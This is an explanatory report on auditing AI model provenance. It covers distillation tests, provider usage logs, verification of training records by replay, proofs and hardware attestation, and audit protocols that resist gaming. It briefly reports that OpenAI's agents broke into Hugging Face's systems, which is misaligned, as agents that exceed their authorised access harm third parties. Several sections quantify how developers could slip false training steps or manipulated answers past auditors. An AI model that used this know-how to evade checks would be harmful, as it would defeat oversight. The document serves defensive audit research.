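The right cut-off for the lead depends on the teacher. When the researchers set it using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 distilled models. All six that it missed were students of Llama 3.3, the only teacher whose answers contained no long reasoning. With the true teacher removed from the list, the test produced no false positives at this cut-off, but it identified the wrong model in five of 19 cases when the researchers set the cut-off without any students of the true teacher. An auditor investigating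 a new commercial model usually has to set the cut-off without such students.

The team also examined models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with an earlier preview version as the reference, DeepSeek's R1 ranked first among candidate teachers by a wide margin. R1 was released between the two versions, so the dates fit. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, but the reference was a much older DeepSeek model.

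Rawat and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Candidate teachers may have learned from one another, and nobody knows which model the method would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rephrased them. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The team has published its code, so researchers without ties to OpenAI can repeat the analysis.

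### What a provider's usage logs add

The company that runs the alleged teacher has records of who asked for which answers and when, evidence that no outsider can get from the student. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

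Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the prompts were repetitive and focused on particular skills, which is unusual for ordinary users, and that some of DeepSeek's asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

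Such records can show that someone collected answers suitable for training, but not what they did with them. They may also leave doubt about who collected the answers, since the accounts were fraudulent and some of the traffic went through resellers. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution, based on internet addresses, account data, patterns of behaviour and reports from unnamed industry partners. An independent auditor would need to see that evidence. Press accounts also conflict, since the skills that The Tech Portal says Moonshot was after are the ones that Tom's Hardware says MiniMax was after, and vice versa.

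*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), a CNN report published that day, says CNN asked all three companies for comment, but it includes no reply from any of them. Anthropic also cited its findings to support American export controls on chips, a policy that would hold back the companies it accused. This is a reason to have someone else check the logs, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

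An auditor could test whether a model was trained on the logged answers. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the provider can take a logged prompt and generate 999 new answers with the same version of its model and the same settings. If the suspected developer didn't train on the logged answer, that answer is one of 1,000 random draws, and the rank test for canaries applies. The auditor can combine the results for many prompts. The test requires the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to the answers, and the provider must have kept the old model and the full prompts. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be plenty, although later training could have weakened the traces.

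Without a link of this kind, an accusation about a particular model is hard to assess. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had criticised American claims of distillation for lack of evidence. Anthropic's February report accused Moonshot of collecting Claude's answers, but that alone doesn't show that Moonshot used them to train K3.

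### When a model gives another model's name

When users ask a new model who made it, it sometimes gives the name of a competitor's product. This could result from distillation, if the teacher named itself in some of the training answers. But the web also contains many copied chatbot conversations. A model trained on those pages may learn to answer questions about its identity with a famous name, even if its developer never queried the competitor's model.

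The strength of this evidence depends on how often models without that teacher make the same mistake. If 60% of distilled models and 30% of others sometimes gave the wrong name (invented figures), seeing a model do so would only double the odds that it was distilled. Rawat and colleagues looked for a less obvious trace, unusual characters that are frequent in the output of OpenAI's o1 and o3. All four students they had trained on o1's answers showed the pattern, but so did three of Google's Gemma 3 models, chosen as controls because the team did not expect them to be distilled from o1. The effect was weaker in the Gemma models, so its size was more informative than its presence.

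A model giving its correct name is equally weak evidence that it had no outside teacher, because developers routinely train their models to do so. An auditor who uses these answers should ask many times, in different wordings and languages, without any hidden instructions that tell the model its name. The auditor should also put the same questions to comparable models whose training history is known.

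## Checking the training record by replay, proof and hardware attestation

None of the tests on a finished model can confirm that a developer left certain data out, or that the weights began as random numbers. To check those claims, an auditor needs the record of the training run. A developer could invent a record, so the auditor also has to check that the recorded steps lead to the model's weights, and this check has to cost much less than training the model again.

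### What a training record holds

A full record contains everything another person would need to repeat the run:

- the training data
- the random seed
- the order in which the developer used the data
- the code and settings, including the size of the training steps
- the checkpoints, ending with the final weights.

The developer commits to these items by publishing a hash of them, called a commitment. Ideally, it does this before training for the data and code, and during training for the checkpoints.

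With a single hash for a whole dataset, the developer would have to hand over everything to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and carries on until only one hash, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes h1 to h4, that gives

root = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third document is in the set, the developer reveals the document, h4 and H(h1, h2), and the auditor recomputes the root. In a set of a billion documents this takes about 30 hashes. Proving that a document is absent is harder, because the auditor has to search the whole set or an index that covers all of it.

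### From Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning in 2021 to help settle who had trained a model. The developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. The auditor then reruns training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results with the log. Other researchers later forged records that passed this check, using less computation than honest training requires.

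*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, called Proof-of-Training-Data. The record must establish which data produced the weights, even if the developer is willing to spend more on forging it than on the original training.

Their first safeguard takes most of the choice of seed away from the developer. The seed is

s = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

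where d1 to dn are the training documents and r is a number that the developer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public procedures turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document produces an unrelated seed, and with it unrelated starting weights and a different order. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and afterwards find another that fits the same checkpoints.

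The second safeguard uses temporary overfitting, the tendency of a model to predict its most recent training text unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on document d

with both losses taken at checkpoint W. The test is a form of membership inference, but here the auditor can use the checkpoint saved immediately after the document's supposed use, when the trace is strongest. In an honest record, each stretch of data should have its highest average M at the very next checkpoint.

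The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the documents in each stretch would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training did. The test detected records joined from two different runs, as well as checkpoints that no training had produced. It also gave a useful upper estimate of how much declared data the developer had skipped, even when it was only 5%. An auditor can then rerun the suspicious stretches.

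The method did much worse with undeclared additions, because nobody can calculate M for a document they don't know about. This is the most important gap for an exclusion claim. When the team added 50% more text to one stretch, the overfitting test looked normal. The weights had moved further than expected, which would give an auditor a reason to rerun that stretch, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller additions would go undetected and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

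The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own data during training, so the developer cannot derive the seed from the data in advance.

### How much of the run to replay

Replay means recomputing selected training steps to see whether they give the recorded result. It can expose undeclared data even if the auditor doesn't know what the data are, because recomputing a step with the declared batch will give different weights from those recorded.

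Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability q, and k steps in the record are false. One false step escapes with probability 1 − q, and all of them escape with probability (1 − q)^k. So

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| False steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
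| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An auditor who replays 1% of the training steps and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that fewer than 300 steps were false. Ten false steps would usually go unnoticed. In the second stage of OLMo 2's training, each step used about 2 million tokens, so ten steps could hold more than a hundred novels. To catch a single false step 95% of the time, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run.

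Random replay is good evidence that all but a small share of the steps in a training record are accurate, but it is weak evidence that a particular book was not used in training, because the book could have been used only in those few inaccurate steps.

The calculation holds only if the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will choose. As with canaries, the auditor can use a public random number to choose them after the developer has committed to the whole run. If the auditor draws a fixed number of segments during training, the developer will know when the checking is over. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, identify this weakness in their own design and suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, so that the developer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

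### Why honest replays do not match exactly

The calculation also assumes that replay detects every false step it examines. This is difficult because two computers can run the same training step correctly and get different results.

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of a calculation. The differences are tiny at first but grow over many training steps. Even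 one changed digit gives the weights a completely different hash, so comparing hashes would reject honest developers.

One answer is to accept any result that comes close enough. SciCheck measures the error of a replayed segment as

e = distance between the replayed and recorded end weights / distance the replay moved the weights

An exact match gives 0, and a segment whose recorded weights never changed gives 1. The auditor sets the tolerance by replaying segments of an honest run and adding a safety margin. On a small image classifier whose calculations were not exactly repeatable, this produced tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84. In one trial with a tolerance of 0.65, a segment passed although the simulated cheat had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. A loose tolerance thus protects honest developers but lets some false segments through.

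Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead. The developer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the network. When a value is so close to halfway that another GPU might round it the other way, the developer logs which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. With these logs, three different types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual.

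Exact agreement makes disputes easier to settle. If the two sides' final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With a million checkpoints, about 20 comparisons find the first one that differs, and a judge only has to rerun the short interval before it. But the auditor first has to retrain the whole model. The researchers also leave for future work the case of training spread over many machines, which every large model needs.

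### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the checking onto the developer's own machines. A recording program runs alongside the training and repeats some steps on the same hardware, which avoids the mismatch between different GPUs. It works as follows:

1. At the start, the program records hashes of the starting weights, of the optimiser's state (the running averages that many training methods keep) and of the compiled code for one training step.
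2. For each step, it records a short summary of the weights and of the optimiser's state before and after, plus a hash of the batch of data.
3. It calculates a pseudorandom number from these entries. If the number is below a cut-off, the program repeats the step and compares the results. The cut-off in the tests selected 1% of steps.
4. It adds the hash of the previous entry, signs the new one and never uses that signing key again. The entries form a chain, so altering an old one breaks every link after it.

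Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller sketch of them. It multiplies each matrix of weights θ by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q:

sketch = H(θQ)

To avoid detection, anyone who swaps in different weights between two steps has to leave the sketch θQ unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that, for a random Q, such a change almost certainly has to alter many weights, so the program is likely to catch it when checking individual weights. They also used optimisation to look for harmful changes that would leave the sketch of a 100-million-weight model unchanged, but the sketch exposed every attempt they report.

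For each batch, the program stores a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens. An auditor can then hash a passage in the same way and look for a match to test whether it was included, or confirm that there is no match to test whether it was excluded. This comes much closer to checking an exclusion claim than any test on a finished model does.

The search finds only exact wording, however, so it misses paraphrases. When both the data and the weights are open, Liu and Sharma claim protection against hidden additions and against false statements that a developer withheld something. When only the weights are open, they claim protection only against hidden additions.

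They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system caught nearly all changes that were large enough, by the standards of earlier research, to corrupt a model. For models split across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Part of the checking happens while the GPUs are waiting for each other, which helps explain the low overhead. Nobody has yet measured the overhead on the thousands of GPUs that leading developers use for training.

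The replay formula still applies. With 1% of steps repeated, one undeclared batch has about a 99% chance of escaping.

The recording program runs on a machine that the developer controls. In the fast version, obfuscation protects the program, and the auditor has to trust that the developer can't modify it, imitate it or extract its code. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and their mathematical proof does not establish it. A slower version would replace the obfuscation with the kind of cryptographic proof described below.

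A developer with 300 false steps would escape detection in about one run in 20, so the auditor has to register every attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure. The protocol also limits the size of the training code, because a developer could otherwise hide data inside it.

### OVIG and SciCheck

Two other recent systems have someone outside the developer's control do the replay. OVIG is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The customer fixes the data, their order and the seed, and the company commits to its checkpoints after training. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals.

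*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, whereas most earlier systems compare weights. The researchers measured how much gradients from honest training differ across ten types of GPU and set the tolerance at three times that amount. In a test on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model with 2,000-step intervals, a check on the distance between weights accepted every targeted manipulation they tried, while the gradient check rejected them all. The tolerance also worked fairly well on new datasets and hardware, wrongly rejecting at most 1.1% of honest intervals. The researchers ran these tests on their own method, and they make no claim about tampering that keeps the gradients within the tolerance.

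SciCheck is for scientists who check each other's work. The auditor trains a reference model, uses it to judge whether the submitted run's statistics look normal, and replays ten segments of the run. The statistics exposed strong tampering with gradients but were nearly useless against invented records, because a cheat can copy statistics from genuine training. Every detector Nguyen and colleagues tried on invented records had an AUC of at most 0.56.

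Replay accounted for most of the detections. If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor replays n of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − s)^n. When 10% of a run was invented, the formula predicts that replaying ten segments would miss about 35% of cases. The observed miss rate was 31% to 49%, depending on the type of model. By the same formula, catching 95% of cases would take 29 segments.

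| | Training Witnesses | OVIG | SciCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who replays | A program on the developer's machines | A committee | Another scientist |
| Amount replayed | 1% of steps | 5% of intervals | Ten segments of 50 steps |
| Largest model in the cost tests | 2 billion weights | 4 billion weights, of which training changed 24.9 million | About 500,000 weights |
| Cost | Up to 1.19× the time and 1.11× the memory | 14.3% more computing | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |
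| Main trust assumption | The developer can't tamper with the program | Most committee members are honest | The scientist who checks is honest |

SciCheck requires so much computation because the auditor has to do a full training run to produce the reference model. After that, replaying each additional submission takes only a second or two. OVIG's figure excludes the one-time work of measuring the tolerance.

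If 5% of OVIG's intervals are replayed, a single false interval has only a 5% chance of being selected. To deter cheating despite those odds, the system requires the company to pay a deposit, which it loses if the committee finds a false interval. Ignoring any savings on computing, the deposit has to be about 20 times what the company would gain by cheating. In Su and colleagues' example, the deposit was about $500, which is reasonable for deterring a contractor from skipping some work. A developer trying to hide its use of pirated books could have far more at stake, so an auditor in that kind of dispute would need to replay a much larger share of the intervals.

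### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. For training, the developer might prove that running a program with a certain hash on data with a second hash and starting weights with a third produces weights with a fourth. The developer translates the calculation into a large system of equations and generates a short proof that it knows values that satisfy them all. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

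The auditor then never sees the data and doesn't have to trust the developer or its machines, but still has to trust the underlying cryptography and the software that writes the equations and checks the proof.

The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step with 16 images, on a model with 10 million weights. Their own method took about 6 seconds for training and auditing together. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a newer system called VeriLoRA that handles models with up to 13 billion weights and takes about 250 seconds per step. It covers a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. Proving 10,000 such steps one after another would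 still take 29 days. For full training of a leading model, the preprint cites an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

Rounding is a problem for proofs too. The existing systems in the comparison convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs round at every stage. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights.

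Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would prove the rounded calculation itself and add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. The developer would commit to intermediate results during training and later prove randomly chosen entries. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a check of 4,605 randomly chosen entries would miss all the wrong ones with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. The check would nearly always miss an error in a single entry. The auditor would also install a device to record traffic between the developer's machines, because otherwise all the evidence would come from the developer.

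Nobody has built this system, and the total cost is the designers' estimate. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, both of which leading developers use.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with it, and the program can have its inputs and outputs signed in the same way. The auditor checks the signatures against the manufacturer's public records.

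A valid attestation is evidence that a genuine chip ran a particular program on particular inputs. It doesn't show that the program does what the developer says, so somebody still has to read the code. A large training run would need attestations from all the machines that took part, linked so that the output of one step is the input of the next.

The chip performs the ordinary calculation and adds protection around it, which takes far less computation than proving each multiplication. However, Srivastava and colleagues note that training slows down inside the protected area of Nvidia's H100.

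Hardware attestation requires the auditor to trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys. According to Srivastava and colleagues, all guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Su and colleagues say recent research has found weaknesses in protected hardware running AI workloads. Such weaknesses matter more than usual in an audit, because the party being audited owns the machines and can work on them undisturbed.

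Agreements between countries also face a political difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies make such chips, and a government may not want to rely on a foreign one. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

Attestation could be more useful alongside replay than in place of it. If a recorder like Liu and Sharma's ran inside a protected area, the auditor would no longer depend on obfuscation alone, and replay by an outside party could still expose a chip that had signed something false.

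### Tying the record to the released model

Even a flawless record, with every replay and proof in order, is no evidence about a released model that came from a different run.

SciCheck, as described, does not require the committed segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor can close this gap with little computation by checking that the hash at the end of each segment matches the one at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted file. OVIG and Training Witnesses both include a check that links the final weights to the record.

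The released file may differ from the last checkpoint for innocent reasons. Developers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, or add a final round of fine-tuning. The record has to include those steps, or the hashes won't match and the auditor can't tell a routine conversion from a substitution.

If customers reach the model only through an online service, the auditor also needs to know which model file the service uses to answer their queries. Inspecting the servers establishes this only for the day of the inspection. Attestation could establish it for each reply if the chip signed the hash of the weights along with the output.

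The auditor should also check the starting weights, because a run that starts from another company's weights can have a perfect record from the first step to the last. If the developer claims to have trained from scratch, the auditor should regenerate the starting weights from the seed and compare them with the first checkpoint. If the developer says it started from a parent model, the earlier history is in that model's training record, but many parent models don't have one.

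### Checking the data behind the hashes

A commitment fixes what a file contains but not where it came from, a weakness it shares with nuclear material accounts. If a developer commits to a folder of scraped articles under the label "licensed news archive", replay will still reproduce the weights perfectly, because the label isn't used in the calculation.

An auditor has to open some of the files to check the labels. With a Merkle tree, the developer can reveal a random sample of documents and prove that they belong to the committed set, while keeping the rest private. The auditor can then compare the sample with the licensor's copies and the contracts.

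The training record can prove that a developer trained on a certain file of questions and answers, but it doesn't identify the model that wrote the answers. A developer that claims to have used no outputs from a competitor's model would also have to show how it produced the file, for example with logs from its own servers.

Developers also filter ordinary text before training and sometimes have a model reword it, so a search of the committed batches covers only the final wording. Developers should therefore commit to the original documents and the preparation software as well as the finished batches, so that the auditor can replay part of the preparation just as it replays the training.

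## Choosing comparison standards and protecting them from gaming

Together, the tests of training data, descent and training records use six kinds of comparison standard. Any of these standards can mislead an honest auditor, and a developer who knows them in detail may be able to game them.

| Standard | How it goes wrong innocently | What a developer who knows it could do | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
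| Unused data | It differs from the disputed data in date, subject or style | Supply comparison data that favour its case | Decide by lottery, before training, which items to leave out |
| Unrelated models | They share web data or design with the suspected model | Shape a model to fall within the normal range | Measure the range again as new models appear, and keep some controls secret |
| Candidate parents | The real parent is missing, so a relative ranks first | Start from a model that no auditor holds | Allow the answer "none of these", and ask for early checkpoints |
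| Probe questions | They are too few, or cover one subject | Adjust the model's answers to known questions | Keep some questions private and replace them regularly |
| Documented lineages | The labels come from developers' own statements | Misstate a parent | Use models whose training an outsider ran or watched |
| Trusted reruns | Different hardware or software changes the result | Present only the most favourable of many runs | Register every run in advance |

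### Why unrelated models can look related

REEF, an older test of whether one model descends from another, gives both models the same 200 questions and compares their internal activations. It treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports REEF scores for 672 pairs of unrelated models, all of them above 0.5.

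The formula caused part of the error. With 200 questions and 8,192 activations per question, even two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which a standard correction reduced to 0.001. But seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other after the correction. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers, most scores fell to between 0.31 and 0.54. Training had therefore made the models more alike, probably because their developers used similar data for similar purposes.

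Raising the cut-off would not have been enough, because one small Qwen model scored 0.674 with its own fine-tuned version and 0.685 with another Qwen model that Tang and colleagues count as unrelated.

If developers keep training on the same web pages and one another's models' outputs, unrelated models may become even more alike. Auditors therefore need to remeasure the normal range of similarity as new models appear. A model that failed last year might then pass this year without any change to its weights, so an auditor should state which version of the standard a result relies on.

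The list of candidate parents also needs updating. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly rely on cut-offs found by trial and error or pick the most similar candidate. It proposes reporting a set of possible sources with a statistical guarantee. This more honestly expresses doubt about which of several closely related models is the parent, but the set can't include a parent that the auditor never considered.

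### Wrong labels and unstable names

Auditors set cut-offs using models whose origins they think they know. Suppose a reference collection contains 1,000 pairs labelled as unrelated, 50 of which are really parent and descendant (invented figures). An auditor who wants a false positive rate of 1% picks a score that only ten of the 1,000 pairs exceed. If the test works well, those ten are all mislabelled relatives. The cut-off is then so high that the test misses the other 40, and it will miss about 80% of derived models elsewhere too. A developer who misstates a model's parent, even by accident, can therefore weaken the test for everyone.

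Models behind commercial services can also change while their names stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 responses, each with an identifier for the configuration that produced it. The steadiest name, a dated version meant to stay fixed, returned 37 different identifiers, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its responses.

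The identifiers also reflect hardware and serving software, so these figures don't show that OpenAI changed the weights. But answers from March and May may have come from different systems even if the model name was the same. An auditor can reduce this problem by querying the suspected model and the reference model at the same time, or avoid it for the reference model by using one whose weights the auditor holds.

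### When the developer controls the answers

In most tests of outputs, the auditor sends questions to the developer's service, and the developer controls the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the library look cleaner than Meta's advertising was.

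Godinot and colleagues calculate how few false answers it takes to pass an audit. Their example is a fairness audit, which checks whether a system approves two groups of people at similar rates:

false answers needed = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, two false answers are enough to hide an excess gap of 0.01. Tests of descent have the same weakness but are less fragile. In the earlier example, the model agreed with its alleged parent on 62% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 58%, so changing 120 answers would close the gap.

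False answers are hard to spot by inspection. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on the answers of 1,500 small classifiers, where half of the answers belonged to a different input. Detectors that saw only the final answers had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw scores and all the hidden layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69. The classifiers took only five input values each, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models. The same difficulty still applies, because a plausible answer need not contain any trace of the input it came from.

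An auditor needs some independent knowledge of what the answers should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Godinot et al., 2025) considers a platform that shows the auditor a different model from the one its users get. The auditor defends against this by using prior knowledge of roughly which answers are likely. For a language model, the auditor could also ask some of the questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare those replies with the ones it gets as an auditor. Godinot and colleagues point out that prior knowledge helps only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

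The audited company may also control the scope of the investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not have found much outside those questions, though these limits don't show that OpenAI hid anything.

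### Commit first, challenge afterwards

A developer can't tailor its evidence to a check it hasn't seen, so an auditor can use a rule often called commit-then-challenge. The developer first commits to what it will be judged on, and the auditor then chooses what to check.

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol for fairness audits along these lines:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of questions.
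2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the answers.
3. The auditor draws a random subset and reads only those answers. A technique called private information retrieval hides from the provider which ones the auditor reads.

The provider now has to spread its false answers over the whole set. The auditor also holds a few check questions whose correct answers it already knows, and one wrong answer to any of them exposes the provider. If m of n answers are false, k is the number of check questions and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise one of them, then

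chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

In one example, based on data about criminal defendants, a provider wants to hide half of the gap between two groups. In an ordinary audit, it needs 39 false answers out of 1,389. Godinot and colleagues calculate that under the protocol it needs 156 out of 2,778, twice the share. With 50 check questions, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%.

That gain is probably overstated. Godinot and colleagues used 156 changed answers, enough to remove the gap completely, because the safety margin in their proof was larger than the permitted gap, so no number of changes could meet the proof's condition. A provider that accepts some risk of failing needs fewer. By the usual formula for sampling error, changing about 95 answers would give the provider the 80% chance of passing that they assumed, and would lower the chance of detection to about 75%. Detection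 was also very poor when one group was small. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the questions, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Fetching an answer from a gigabyte of data takes only about 0.12 seconds of computing time. The main limitation is that the provider knows the large set in advance and can prepare for all of it.

In a provenance audit, the developer can commit to the model file instead of a list of answers. It deposits a hash of the weights before the auditor reveals any questions, so it has no list of questions to prepare for. The auditor then reveals the questions or keeps them private, and someone other than the developer runs them on that file.

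The rule also helps with comparison data. Godinot and colleagues cite research showing that a company that picks the sample can make a biased system look fair, and a developer who supplies the "unused" documents for a membership test has the same freedom. The developer can remove that freedom by committing to a pool of documents before training and letting a public lottery decide which half to leave out. This produces well-matched unused data, but the developer has to give up half the pool and plan the audit before training.

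A commitment covers only what the developer chooses to submit. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines developers who produce many models and disclose the one that looks best. Rerunning the same code on the same data would reproduce that model but reveal nothing about the others. The suggested remedy is for the developer to register in advance its plan for choosing a model, and for the auditor to check the code and data against that plan. Registration exposes some of the developer's research plans, so it may insist on keeping the register sealed.

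### The trajectory-fingerprint study

Public test questions, like the fixed laboratory cycle for cars, let the party under test prepare in advance. *Stemma* (2026), which uses models' outputs to test whether one descends from another, draws most of its questions from one public collection. The paper acknowledges that a developer could change a model's behaviour on such questions, but it does not test how much this would weaken detection.

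Tang and colleagues did test this for their own method, TrFP, in October 2026. A language model processes text in layers, each of which changes the model's internal state. TrFP records how large each change is:

ρ = size of the change made by the layer / size of the state before it

It also records the change in ρ from the previous layer and how far the state has moved from its starting point. The auditor subtracts the average over all questions, leaving only the differences between questions. The method then compares the two models' numbers by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and reports a match at 0.5 or above.

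TrFP correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. The researchers then simulated a developer who knows the whole method but not the owner's questions. They adjusted two models, Falcon3-7b and Qwen3-1.7b, to score low on similarity for 200 questions of their own. Similarity on those questions fell towards −1, so a test that relied on them would have failed. Similarity on the owner's 200 private questions stayed above 0.5 throughout. Stronger adjustment lowered it only slightly more and made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

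This is good evidence for keeping questions private, but it has limits. Both models are small by commercial standards, and the same people designed the method and the attack. The "private" questions came from ToxiGen, a published dataset, and the attackers' questions came from another, TruthfulQA. The study therefore shows that adjustment to one public dataset carried over poorly to another. Because it does not show what would happen if a developer guessed the right dataset, an auditor should write new questions. Tang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

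### Keeping private questions private

An auditor who holds the weights can run the same questions many times without anyone else seeing them. Questions sent to a developer's service end up in its logs, so the auditor should treat them as used up, and replacing them takes work. TrFP's results were erratic with 10 to 20 questions and stabilized at about 100 to 200. At 200 per audit, a stock of 2,000 would last for about ten audits.

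Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using a public set of questions that anyone can repeat alongside a private set that changes over time. A model whose developer has prepared for the public set will behave differently on the private one. The auditor should create both sets by randomly dividing a single pool of questions, because a difference in subject between the sets could also produce a gap. In an invented example with 200 questions in each set, a suspected model agrees with its alleged parent on 40% of the public questions and 60% of the private ones. That gap is four standard deviations, far too large to be explained by the random split.

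Different organisations could also hold separate sets, so that a leak at one does not spoil the other sets. If a model failed every set except one, that would suggest a leak at the organisation holding the set it passed. Each organisation would have to pay for its own questions and control models.

Test questions also have to look like ordinary use, or a dishonest provider can treat them differently. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use. Natural-looking questions are usually less informative. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the most efficient test queries for image classifiers were easy to recognise, and that disguising them removed most of their advantage. For language models, Nikolić and colleagues' test of descent did about as well with 500 chosen prompts as with 3,000 random ones, so an auditor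 who avoids the chosen prompts might need six times as many.

These precautions have limits. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of questions is effective when the provider has already optimised its model against those questions. They recommend hardware attestation when the provider has a reason to conceal changes.

### Blind trials on models of known origin

Auditors also need testing, since published error rates mostly come from the people who designed the methods. In a blind trial, an independent organisation gives the auditor models under code names and compares the auditor's findings with the models' true origins. The organisation should train the models itself or watch others train them, because the origins listed in model cards are only developers' claims.

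The most important cases are the difficult ones, including separately trained models that share data and design, descendants with a lot of further training, and models whose parents are missing from the auditor's list. Some should contain changes the auditor has not prepared for. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, detectors of false statements by language models had an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new types.

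A trial has to be large to establish a low false positive rate. As with the random sample of licences, an auditor must test 299 unrelated models without a false match to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, or 59 to be confident that it is below 5%. Models closely related to each other add little evidence. Tang and colleagues tested 672 unrelated pairs, but the models come from seven families, which form only 21 pairs. With 21 independent tests and no false matches, the false positive rate could still be as high as 13%.

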